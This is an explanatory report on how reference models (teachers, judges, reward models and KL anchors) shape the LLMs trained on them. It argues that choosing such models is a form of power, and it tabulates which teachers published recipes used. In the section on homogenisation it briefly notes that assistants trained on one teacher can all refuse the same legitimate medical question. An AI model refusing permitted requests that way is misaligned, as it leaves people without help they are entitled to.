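# Who selects the reference models that other models are trained to resemble

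## How one model is trained to resemble another

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers of leading models no longer train them on human writing alone. They usually also use another model to provide answers for the new model to copy, to grade the new model's answers, or to serve as a reference that the new model must stay close to.

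This report uses "reference model" for any model that developers train another model to imitate, to earn high scores from, or to stay close to. Technical papers tend to use the term only for the third kind. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, the reference model is "usually the initial SFT model", meaning an earlier version of the model being trained. The broader sense is useful because all three arrangements raise the same questions about who chose the reference model and what traits it passed on.

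### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents and not much else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if listing quiz questions.

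Supervised fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into something like an assistant. The developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to reproduce those answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a scoring system gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so each has a different starting model.

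The order and number of rounds vary a lot between labs. The biggest change has been in the source of the example answers. By Lambert's account, the recipe behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 fine-tuning examples, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from late 2024, used about a million, mostly from other models. Lambert thinks models have more or less replaced human writers as the source of fine-tuning data, since strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can. Human judgements of which answer is better have been replaced more slowly, and the big labs still guard theirs as a competitive asset.

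### Imitation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the older, stricter sense, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named the method and gave it its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked with image and speech classifiers, and wanted to compress a large, slow model into a small one that took little computation to run.

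A classifier computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each option $i$, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities, which is useful because the probabilities a good teacher gives to wrong answers carry information. In Hinton and colleagues' example, a classifier will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. Suppose the logits for car, truck and carrot are 10, 3 and -2 (invented numbers). At $T=1$ the probabilities are about 0.999, 0.0009 and 0.000006, and a student that tries to match them learns almost nothing except "car". At $T=5$ they are about 0.75, 0.18 and 0.07, so the student can also learn that the picture looks more like a truck than a carrot.

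The student then trains on a weighted average of two terms. Write $p_i$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q_i$ for the student's, both at the same raised temperature, and $c$ for the correct option:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log q_i\Big) + \lambda\,\big(-\log q_c^{(T=1)}\big)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy with the teacher's "soft targets", and it is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Raising the temperature scales this term's gradient by about $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ restores the balance between the two terms. The second term, computed at ordinary temperature, falls as the student gives the correct answer more probability. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with a considerably lower weight on this second term, which is the only one that depends on the correct answer. The first term moves each of the student's logits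 in proportion to the gap $q_i - p_i$, whether the teacher is right or wrong.

In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

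A language model's options are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the first term applies at every position in a text, so the strict method requires the teacher's probability for every token at every position. Companies that sell access to a model through an API, an interface for programs, typically return just the text. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, this makes the strict method impossible with such a teacher, and what people now call distillation is mostly the looser practice of training on generated answers (which some providers' terms of service restrict). Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) note in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* that models from different families also cut text into tokens differently, so their probabilities do not line up even when both are available.

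The looser form has a simpler loss. The teacher writes some reasoning $\hat r$ and an answer $\hat y$ to each question $x$, and the student, whose probabilities are $P_S$, minimises

$$L = -\sum \log P_S(\hat r, \hat y \mid x).$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a model. In the car example, the teacher would write "truck" about once in 1,100 draws at normal temperature, so a student that sees one answer per question learns what the teacher tends to write but very little about its next most likely answer. A developer can recover some of that information by asking the same question many times, but this costs more.

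Kajitsuka and colleagues describe the usual filter, which keeps a teacher's answer only when its final result matches a known solution. This catches mistakes in mathematics but does not screen for phrasing, tone or method, and it cannot be applied to questions with no agreed solution. Their advice on picking a teacher is also about accuracy. They found that training Qwen2.5 students on a teacher's worked mathematics often made them worse, so they advise developers to check first that distillation helps at all, and then to choose the stronger teacher if the candidates differ a lot in performance.

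Developers with full access to a teacher can use a newer method, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for each token the student chose. The training signal for a token is $\log \pi_T - \log \pi_\theta$, the log of the teacher's probability minus the log of the student's. If the teacher gives a token 0.5 and the student gave it 0.1, the signal is about +1.6 and the token becomes more likely; if the numbers are swapped, the signal is about -1.6. This lets the student learn from its own mistakes, in situations that the teacher's own writing might never have reached. Lambert reports that several labs now finish training this way, sometimes with ten or more specialist teachers for one student. The teachers are mostly the lab's own models, and the developers can set each teacher's weight for each prompt.

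### Scoring

A reference model can also shape a student without supplying a word of its training text. It only has to supply the scores.

The classic instrument is a reward model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for which one a person (or another model) preferred, and train the reward model so that the preferred answer scores higher. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

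$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_i - r_j))}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a one-half chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is about 0.73. Only the gap between scores matters, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Reward models are language models whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, so the maker of the underlying model also influences the scores, though less visibly. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured differences in values that come from the underlying model.

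A judge is a language model that scores or compares answers according to written instructions, usually without special training. Anthropic's Constitutional AI was the first large, documented use of a judge for training. The developers wrote a list of principles, and a model picked whichever of two answers better fitted a principle. Price explains much of the popularity of judges. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, and model labels have little noise and a lot of bias. This matters for influence because noise averages out over a large dataset, while the student model picks up a consistent bias in full.

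Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. One that Lambert reprints, for a request to suggest artefacts for a museum exhibit, has hard rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture) and softer principles, such as engaging language that stimulates curiosity. Competent judges will agree on whether a response lists five artefacts but may disagree on whether its language is engaging, so the choice of judge matters more the more subjective a criterion is. A language model often writes the rubric too, and somebody has to choose that reference model as well. The judge can also be another company's model. Interconnects recounts that Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude, Anthropic's model, as a rubric-based grader for reinforcement learning.

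For mathematics and code, a short program can often check the result and assign the score, in which case the reward doesn't depend on a reference model.

Wherever the scores come from, a common next step is to standardise them within a group. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the method, under the name group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question the model in training writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper, and each gets a score $r_i$. The algorithm then computes

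$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and uses $A_i$ as the training signal for every token in answer $i$. Tokens in answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and tokens in answers with a negative one less so.

If four answers score 2, 4, 6 and 8, their mean is 5 and their deviations from it are -3, -1, 1 and 3. The squared deviations average 5, so the standard deviation is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. Dividing each deviation by the standard deviation gives signals of about -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (Some software divides the sum of squares by three instead of four, which makes the standard deviation slightly larger and moves the signals slightly closer to zero.) If a more generous judge adds 3 to every score, the mean rises to 8, but the deviations and signals stay the same. Doubling every score also leaves the signals unchanged.

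So a judge's strictness makes no difference if it applies equally to every answer, but leniency towards only some answers matters a great deal. If the judge adds its 3 points only to the answer that had 4, perhaps because it favours that answer's style, the scores are 2, 7, 6 and 8 and the signals become about -1.65, 0.55, 0.11 and 0.99. Training now encourages an answer it would have discouraged, and the signals for all the other answers fall, including the best one's.

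Critics object to dividing by the standard deviation because it inflates small differences when nearly all the answers to a question get the same score. Lambert describes one variant that omits this step. In that variant, doubling the scores matters, but adding a constant to them still does not.

### The tie to the starting model

Training against a reward for too long tends to spoil a model. Lambert lists the symptoms: repeated text, sudden changes of language, followable mathematics with badly wrong results. The standard precaution is to charge a price for moving away from the starting model. The price is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

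$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ the model in training, $x$ a prompt and $y$ an answer. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and grows large when the new model puts weight on answers that the old one rarely gave. The full objective is then

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

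Christian and colleagues write it in this way, so that a large $\beta$ means a loose tie. Lambert and *DeepSeekMath* multiply the penalty by $\beta$ where this version divides by it, and for them a large $\beta$ means a tight one. (It is an easy thing to trip over when comparing papers.)

The objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by reweighting the old one,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big),$$

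with $Z(x)$ as whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few lines of algebra turn the objective into $\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z(x) - D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. In words: the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$.

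Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 and answer B 0.2, the reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and $\beta = 1$. A's weight stays at 0.8, while B's becomes $0.2 \times e$, or about 0.54. Dividing both by their sum, 1.34, gives probabilities of about 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, so A is still more likely even though B has the higher reward.

The 60/40 split scores highest under the objective, at about 0.30. Leaving the probabilities unchanged scores 0.20. Always answering B would earn the full reward of 1, but the penalty would be $\log(1/0.2)$, about 1.61, for a total of -0.61. For B to become as likely as A, $\beta$ times the reward gap would have to reach $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If B had started at 0.001 and A at 0.999, it would have to reach about 6.9. An answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever its reward, because the rule only multiplies the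 starting probabilities.

How much this matters in practice depends on the settings. *DeepSeekMath* used a penalty weight of 0.04, which is $\beta = 25$ in the notation above. Taken at face value, that would give B almost all the probability in the example. The paper also describes a version that resets the anchor to the current model at the start of each round, so the model can move far from its starting point over many rounds. Some developers omit the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, does so and takes its rewards from a rule-based checker, so that stage has neither a judge nor an explicit anchor.

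Even then, the starting model keeps some influence, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model already sometimes produces. There are many ways to do well at a new task, and in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, cited by Lambert, reinforcement learning led to ones close to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning moved the model further away.

Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, does without a separate reward model. It solves the closed form for the reward, which is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$ up to a constant that cancels. It then trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer until the preferred one has gained more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. The formula still anchors training to the starting model, but the judgements come directly from the dataset.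 By Lambert's account, most of the popular collections of such pairs now record a strong model's verdicts on other models' answers.

### Who makes each choice

A developer who downloads a ready-made collection of this kind also adopts its judge, often without comparing it with others. Benchmarks can have a similar effect. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used tests of chat models, use models such as GPT-4 to grade answers, so a team that wants a good result has a reason to aim for what the grader scores highly.

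| Who chooses | What they decide |
|---|---|
| The maker of the reference model | Its training data and intended behaviour; whether outsiders get the parameters, the token probabilities or only text; the terms of use |
| The developer who picks it | The teacher, judge or starting model; the prompts, filters and rubrics; the strength of the KL penalty |
| The author of a dataset or benchmark | The model that wrote or rated the answers in a dataset that others reuse; the judge that a benchmark uses unless someone changes it |

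## The argument that choosing a reference model is a form of power

A developer might pick a teacher model for its mathematics scores, or keep whichever judge model came with a benchmark. These seemingly technical decisions may also determine how the finished model talks, what it refuses and which opinions it treats as reasonable. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls the capacity to build particular values into models "normative or value-encoding power", and describes it as often overlooked. Whether "power" is the right word depends on what counts as power and on how developers use reference models.

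### What kind of power

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) distinguishes "power to", the ability to get things done, from "power over", a relation between people. One party has power over another if it can make the other's life go better or worse, change the other's options, or shape what the other believes and wants. One of Lazar's examples is a chatbot that declines a request. The company may say it is aligning the model with human values. Lazar grants this is partly true, but argues that the company is also using the model to govern its users.

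For Lazar, the moral weight of power depends on how large its effects are, how much of a person's life they cover, and how many people one party can reach. The number of people matters most for reference models, because a reference model will seldom change any one person much. Someone who could shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent would have little power over any one voter but a lot over the result. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) gives an example closer to model training. The chief executive of Northpointe, which sold risk-scoring software to American courts, could tell its engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another, and that instruction could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions.

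Power over people isn't wrong in itself. The more specific complaint is domination, which theories often describe as power that nothing controls or limits, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So a critic of reference models has to show that the people who choose them have this kind of power, and not only that they have influence.

### Four premises and how to test them

The argument needs four claims:

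1. Values and style pass from a reference model to its students.
2. A few reference models serve many students.
3. The people affected can neither see the choice nor contest it.
4. The choice is hard to reverse.

A researcher can test whether values pass from teacher to student by training the same student twice, changing only the teacher. If the two students come out alike, that is evidence against the premise. *JPO* (2026), which trains models to predict criminal judgments, includes a similar test. A small Qwen model learned from worked reasoning by either a larger Qwen model or DeepSeek-V2, then went through the same reinforcement learning in both cases. The DeepSeek student started slightly ahead, but the final scores for articles of law, charges and sentences differed by no more than 0.003. If values behaved the same way, later training would erase the teacher's influence. But these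 scores measure only accuracy, and two students can be equally accurate while reasoning and writing quite differently.

People who claim that a few references serve many students usually cite the small number of model makers. *Position* (2026) argues that a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, define the alignment choices in the available models for everyone else. This is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't show how many references developers use or how much those references differ. If they barely differ, picking one over another confers little power. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) had judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic grade 11 models' answers with the same rubrics, and the three rankings correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. The judges agreed less closely on individual cases (a kappa of about 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and individual scores are what a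 student trains on. The result also weakens the hope that competition between judges will protect variety, because whatever the three have in common reaches the student regardless of which one the developer picks. That overlap is hard to measure, since *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of excess agreement can almost vanish under a different baseline.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that concentrated power is most problematic when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, change providers or obtain review. These criteria can be used to check whether people can see and contest the choice of a reference model. Published training records, real alternatives and a working appeals process would all count against the premise that they cannot.

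Publication alone would not be enough. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, praises the openness of the 79-page "constitution" in which Anthropic describes the values it intends its Claude models to have, but points out that readers have no authority over it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for a constitution. The resulting text overlapped with the company's own by about half, and a model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning tasks. Public input is therefore feasible and would change the content, but a 2026 research agenda in Lawfare finds no established, inclusive process for contesting such documents. Users of a student model are one step further removed, because they may not know that its developer used a teacher, let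 alone whose constitution shaped that teacher.

The last premise fails if a developer can remove the old traits by retraining with a different teacher. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, give several reasons to expect traits to last longer than that: today's models produce data used to train later ones, employees resist changing what they have always done, each generation of AI helps to build the next, and users come to expect familiar behaviour. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a similar worry using a mathematical model in which people and AI systems shape each other's norms. In that model, values that become fixed in highly connected people spread disproportionately to everyone else. A teacher that many developers copy would be in a similar position, although a mathematical model of this kind shows only that such lock-in is possible.

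MacAskill and Davidson also address the best objection to their view, that competition will dictate how models behave and that users can change the rest by instruction or fine-tuning. They answer that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ and all have customers, and that markets put little pressure on behaviour in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis. This shows that companies have room to choose, but not how long a particular choice lasts.

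### Why a better shared system can leave everyone worse off

Even if developers choose freely and each picks the best reference available, the result can be bad. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed how this can happen, using hiring as their example. They use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms and which neither can observe. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own private evaluator or with an algorithm on the market. The algorithm is more accurate, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes, whereas private evaluators make mistakes independently. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing the highest-ranked candidate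 still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the private rankings and 2.2 for the shared one (invented numbers). A private ranking then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared one 60%. The average value of a firm's hire works out as follows:

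| | Rival uses its private ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its private ranking | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 1.282 | 1.239 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. So both adopt it and get 1.239 each, though they would get 1.241 each if both used private rankings. They do worse because the shared ranking removes the second, independent look at a good candidate whom the first firm overlooks. The second firm just takes the next name on the same list. The best candidate goes unhired 12.4% of the time with the shared ranking and 11.6% with private rankings, even though the private rankings are less accurate.

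The general theorem rests on two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be worth more on average than its second. And the firm that moves second must do better against a rival with a less accurate ranking. Write $U_H$ for the expected hire of a firm that moves first with a private ranking. Write $U_{AH}$ and $U_{HH}$ for that of a firm that moves second with a private ranking, after a rival that used the algorithm or a private ranking respectively. Now raise the algorithm's accuracy to the point where a firm whose rival uses it is indifferent between the two options. There, the total value when both use the algorithm is

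$$W_{AA} = U_H + U_{AH} < U_H + U_{HH} = W_{HH}.$$

The inequality follows from the second condition. If the algorithm improves slightly further, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total remains below what private rankings would have given.

The effect is usually small. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case, and with three firms a drop from 0.552 to 0.551. In some ranking models, sharing makes no difference or even helps. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that self-interested choices achieve at least half the best possible total for any number of firms and sources of advice, which they describe as "not that bad". The bound requires every source to be more likely than not to rank any two candidates in the right order. It fails if sources can violate that condition without limit, so it doesn't rule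 out large losses from a shared source with a strong systematic bias.

The hiring model explains the incentive well if developers stand in for firms and a popular teacher stands in for the algorithm. Each developer gains from using the best teacher available, and none takes the loss of variety into account. The model is less useful for understanding harm. Two firms in the model cannot hire the same person, whereas a thousand developers can copy the same answer. The candidates also have true values that a ranking can get wrong, but on a contested moral question there may be no agreed ranking to measure a teacher against.

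### When every system fails the same person

Kleinberg and Raghavan count the losses of firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, look at the applicants. They call it outcome homogenisation when particular people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker they deal with, and they measure it as a ratio:

$$H = \frac{\text{share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{product of the systems' individual failure rates}}$$

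A value of 1 is what independent errors would produce.

If five systems each wrongly reject a tenth of applicants and their errors are independent, the probability that all five reject the same applicant is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If the systems are identical, the probability is one in ten, and $H$, the ratio of the two, is 10,000. Among a million applicants, independent errors would leave about 10 people with nowhere left to apply, while identical systems would leave 100,000. An auditor who checks the systems one at a time will see no difference, because each has a 10% error rate either way.

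Even a small overlap in errors greatly increases the number of applicants whom every system rejects. Suppose a common flaw makes all five systems reject the same 1% of applicants, and the rest of their errors are independent. The systems share only a tenth of their errors, but all five now reject about one applicant in 100, a thousand times the rate if all their errors were independent.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share components tend to fail the same people. With credit and census data, models trained on the same records generally did so more often than models trained on separate samples, at nearly identical error rates. Sharing a starting model gave mixed results. Image classifiers built on one such model, CLIP, had less homogeneous failures than classifiers trained from scratch, contrary to the prediction. In both image and text experiments, training only a thin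 layer on top of a frozen model gave more homogeneous results than fine-tuning the whole model. How developers adapt a starting model therefore matters, as well as which one they choose.

Raghavan has since become one of the main sceptics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that with a fixed number of jobs and candidates, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm, although sharing changes which people they are. The five-systems example gets its result from a fixed pass mark, which lets the number of successful applicants vary. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and fix.

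For hiring, this seems right. Chat models are closer to the case with a fixed pass mark. No quota requires any assistant to answer a given question, so five assistants that learned from the same teacher can all refuse the same legitimate medical question. Hedden and Raghavan accept that sharing would probably exclude more people where opportunities are not exclusive, such as film awards, which can all go to the same actor. They expect competition to soften the effect, because an awards show that always agrees with the others loses its audience. Similarly, an assistant might gain users by answering a question its rivals refuse, if enough people care about that question.

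### Can developers dilute the influence?

A developer does not have to copy everything a teacher produces. It can discard answers it dislikes or combine several teachers, and Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations suggest that combining helps. Firms hired slightly better people when they all shared an average of many independent rankings than when they used separate rankings, and they did worst when they all shared a single ordinary ranking. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) took a similar precaution in evaluation, using three judges from different companies, none of them from the teacher's or the student's model family.

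Mixing teachers dilutes only the quirks that they do not all share. If one teacher in five ends every answer with an offer of further help, the habit appears in 20% of the training examples for a student trained on an equal mix. If all five do it, the habit appears in every example. Filters remove only what somebody thought to look for.

Another reply is that this influence is real but welcome. If traits pass on, honesty and care pass on too, and a good teacher model improves models whose developers would never have paid for the work. MacAskill and Davidson have heard from alignment researchers that good character training helps models behave well in situations the training didn't cover. This is a serious point in favour of careful model makers, but it doesn't answer the complaint about domination, which is about who can check the choice, whether the choice is good or bad.

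### Influence without intent

Max Weber's definition of power, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* treats as classic, ties power to an actor's ability to carry out his own will. A developer who copies a teacher model for its mathematics and accidentally picks up its politics has not carried out any will about politics, so "side effect" may be a better term than "power" in that case.

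In *nobody to shoot*, a dialogue between the theorists Lukes and Hayward (2012), Lukes defends a looser test, under which the powerful are those we can reasonably hold responsible for limits on other people's freedom. Responsibility can extend to effects that a developer foresaw or should have foreseen, so the objection weakens as evidence that traits transfer becomes public. Under Lazar's test, which does not mention intent either, someone very likely has power over others if they can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise, and are not under another agent's effective control. A developer that can choose among several good teacher models meets this test, but one that can afford only a single teacher has much less of a choice to answer for.

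It is harder to say whether the maker of the teacher model holds this kind of power. A company that releases an open-weight model cannot stop anyone from copying it, and one that sells access may find that others train on its outputs against its wishes. In both cases the company influences people it never chose to reach. It cannot undo that influence by correcting its own model, because the correction does not change student models already trained on the old version. But it does control the next version, and if it knows others will copy that version, it is deciding for their users as well as its own.

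Hundreds of developers can separately choose the same teacher model without anyone deciding that there should be only one. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue that no single organisation causes homogeneous outcomes, and that one organisation cannot always fix them alone. Under Lukes's test, it is hard to say who holds power in such a case. Hayward replies that such constraints still have social origins and can often be changed, and that a theory of power that excludes them will not cover everything it was meant to criticise.

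## Records of which teachers and judges developers have used

Developers' own records are a starting point for finding out whether many models are trained to resemble the same few reference models. Developers of open models often publish their training recipes and name the models that wrote or graded their training data. Most developers of closed models don't, so evidence about them tends to come from companies that accuse them of copying.

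### Published recipes

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, keeps some of the fullest records because it releases its training data along with its models. For Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, both from 2024, Ai2 had GPT-4o rate competing answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, then trained its models to prefer the higher-rated answers. For Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model released a year later, the preferred answers came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The theory was that a model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers, so no judge has to compare them. Qwen3-32B also scored answers to open-ended prompts during reinforcement learning.

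DeepSeek and Alibaba have used their own large models to teach smaller ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned six small models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, its reasoning model. Four began as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two as Meta's Llama models. DeepSeek reported that training a small model to copy R1 gave it better reasoning than large-scale reinforcement learning did, and used much less computation. Alibaba trained its smaller Qwen3 models to match the token probabilities of two larger ones, which took about a tenth of the computing time that reinforcement learning needed. Nvidia built its Llama-Nemotron models from Llama, trained them on R1's reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning to make the largest one outperform R1.

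Some Chinese researchers have also written about using American models to train their own. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for a story AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini and assembling 10,750 bilingual examples to train Qwen2.5-72B further. The last three rows of the table come from the Reuters review.

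| Student | Main teacher | Judge | Purpose or reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 (Ai2, 2024) | Several models, including GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Better mathematics, coding and instruction-following |
| Olmo 3 Think (Ai2, 2025) | Qwen3-32B, with Qwen3-0.6B for rejected answers | Qwen3-32B, for open-ended prompts | A wide gap in quality between the two answers |
| Six small models (DeepSeek, 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3, for some of the reasoning examples | Better reasoning for less computation |
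| Smaller Qwen3 models (Alibaba, 2025) | Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B | None at this stage | About a tenth of the computing time |
| Llama-Nemotron (Nvidia, 2025) | DeepSeek-R1, for reasoning | Nvidia's own reward model, for chat | To match R1's reasoning and then pass it |
| A version of Qwen2.5-72B (Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2024) | OpenAI's o1 | Not reported | Reusable bilingual training data |
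| Smaller Qwen models (Alibaba, 2025) | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Not reported | Languages other than Chinese |
| A small planning model (Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, 2026) | GPT-4o | Not reported | Plans for AI agents that program together |

Apart from some of the models behind Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, every main teacher in the table came from OpenAI, Alibaba or DeepSeek. That fits the claim that many models are trained to resemble a few reference models, but the table covers developers who chose to publish rather than a random sample. These developers may favour famous teachers because readers will recognise them.

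In 2025, an American non-profit and an American chipmaker used Chinese models as teachers, while Chinese researchers were using American ones. Political debate about distillation almost always concerns copying by Chinese companies, perhaps because the Chinese teachers in the table are open-weight models that anyone can download and use without breaking a rule.

A few early datasets and benchmarks spread one judge's preferences much further than any single training recipe could. For UltraFeedback (2023), researchers had GPT-4 rate about 256,000 answers to 64,000 prompts, and developers trained many open chat models on the ratings, including Hugging Face's Zephyr. The second version of AlpacaEval used GPT-4 Turbo as both the grader and the baseline for comparing other models. No leading developer would choose GPT-4 as a judge today, but anyone who reuses UltraFeedback's ratings still trains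 on GPT-4's preferences from 2023.

### How developers pick a teacher

Finding a good teacher by trial and error takes a lot of compute, because developers must generate a dataset with each candidate and train a student on it. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRACE, a score that predicts how well a given student will do with a given teacher, using a sample about a sixtieth the size of the full dataset. It doesn't require access to the teacher's internals or a way to check its answers.

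To compute it, a developer has each candidate answer 512 prompts, four times each. For every answer, the developer calculates the student's gradient, which shows how the student's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. The next steps are to compress the gradient to 512 numbers and rescale it for the length of the answer. Call the result $h$. The developer then splits the prompts into ten parts and, for each part $D_i$, uses the other nine to find out which directions of change are common. The score is

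$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i}\;\sum_j \frac{(h\cdot u_j)^2}{\lambda_j + \nu/d},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, the $u_j$ are the directions, and $\lambda_j$ is the share of the other nine parts' gradients that lies along $u_j$, after scaling every gradient to the same length. The small constant $\nu/d$ prevents division by zero. A lower score is better.

If there were only two directions, with invented shares of 0.9 and 0.1, a gradient of length 1 in the common direction would add $1/0.9$, or about 1.1, to the sum, leaving out the small constant. A gradient of the same length in the rare direction would add 10. So a teacher scores badly if its answers require large changes to the student, especially if a few answers change it in a direction that the others don't.

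Panigrahi and colleagues tried 15 teachers from five model families on students with one to three billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking of teachers by GRACE had a correlation of 0.86 with their ranking by the accuracy of the trained LLaMA-1B students. The teacher with the best GRACE score produced a student 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the best one. The gap was 10.8 points with teachers chosen by the size of the gradients alone, and 14.5 points with teachers chosen by gradient diversity alone. Choosing by GRACE also did up to 7.4% better than choosing the most accurate teacher. Google's Gemma models, for example, solved the problems well, but their students did less well than the models' own accuracy suggested. The Gemma models were outliers because their answers were extremely short.

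That last result matters for style because a developer who cares only about mathematics scores may still end up preferring teachers that write long explanations, which the student will also copy. The formula also does little to expose a slant that runs evenly through all of a teacher's answers, since such a slant would add to a common direction, where the penalty is lightest.

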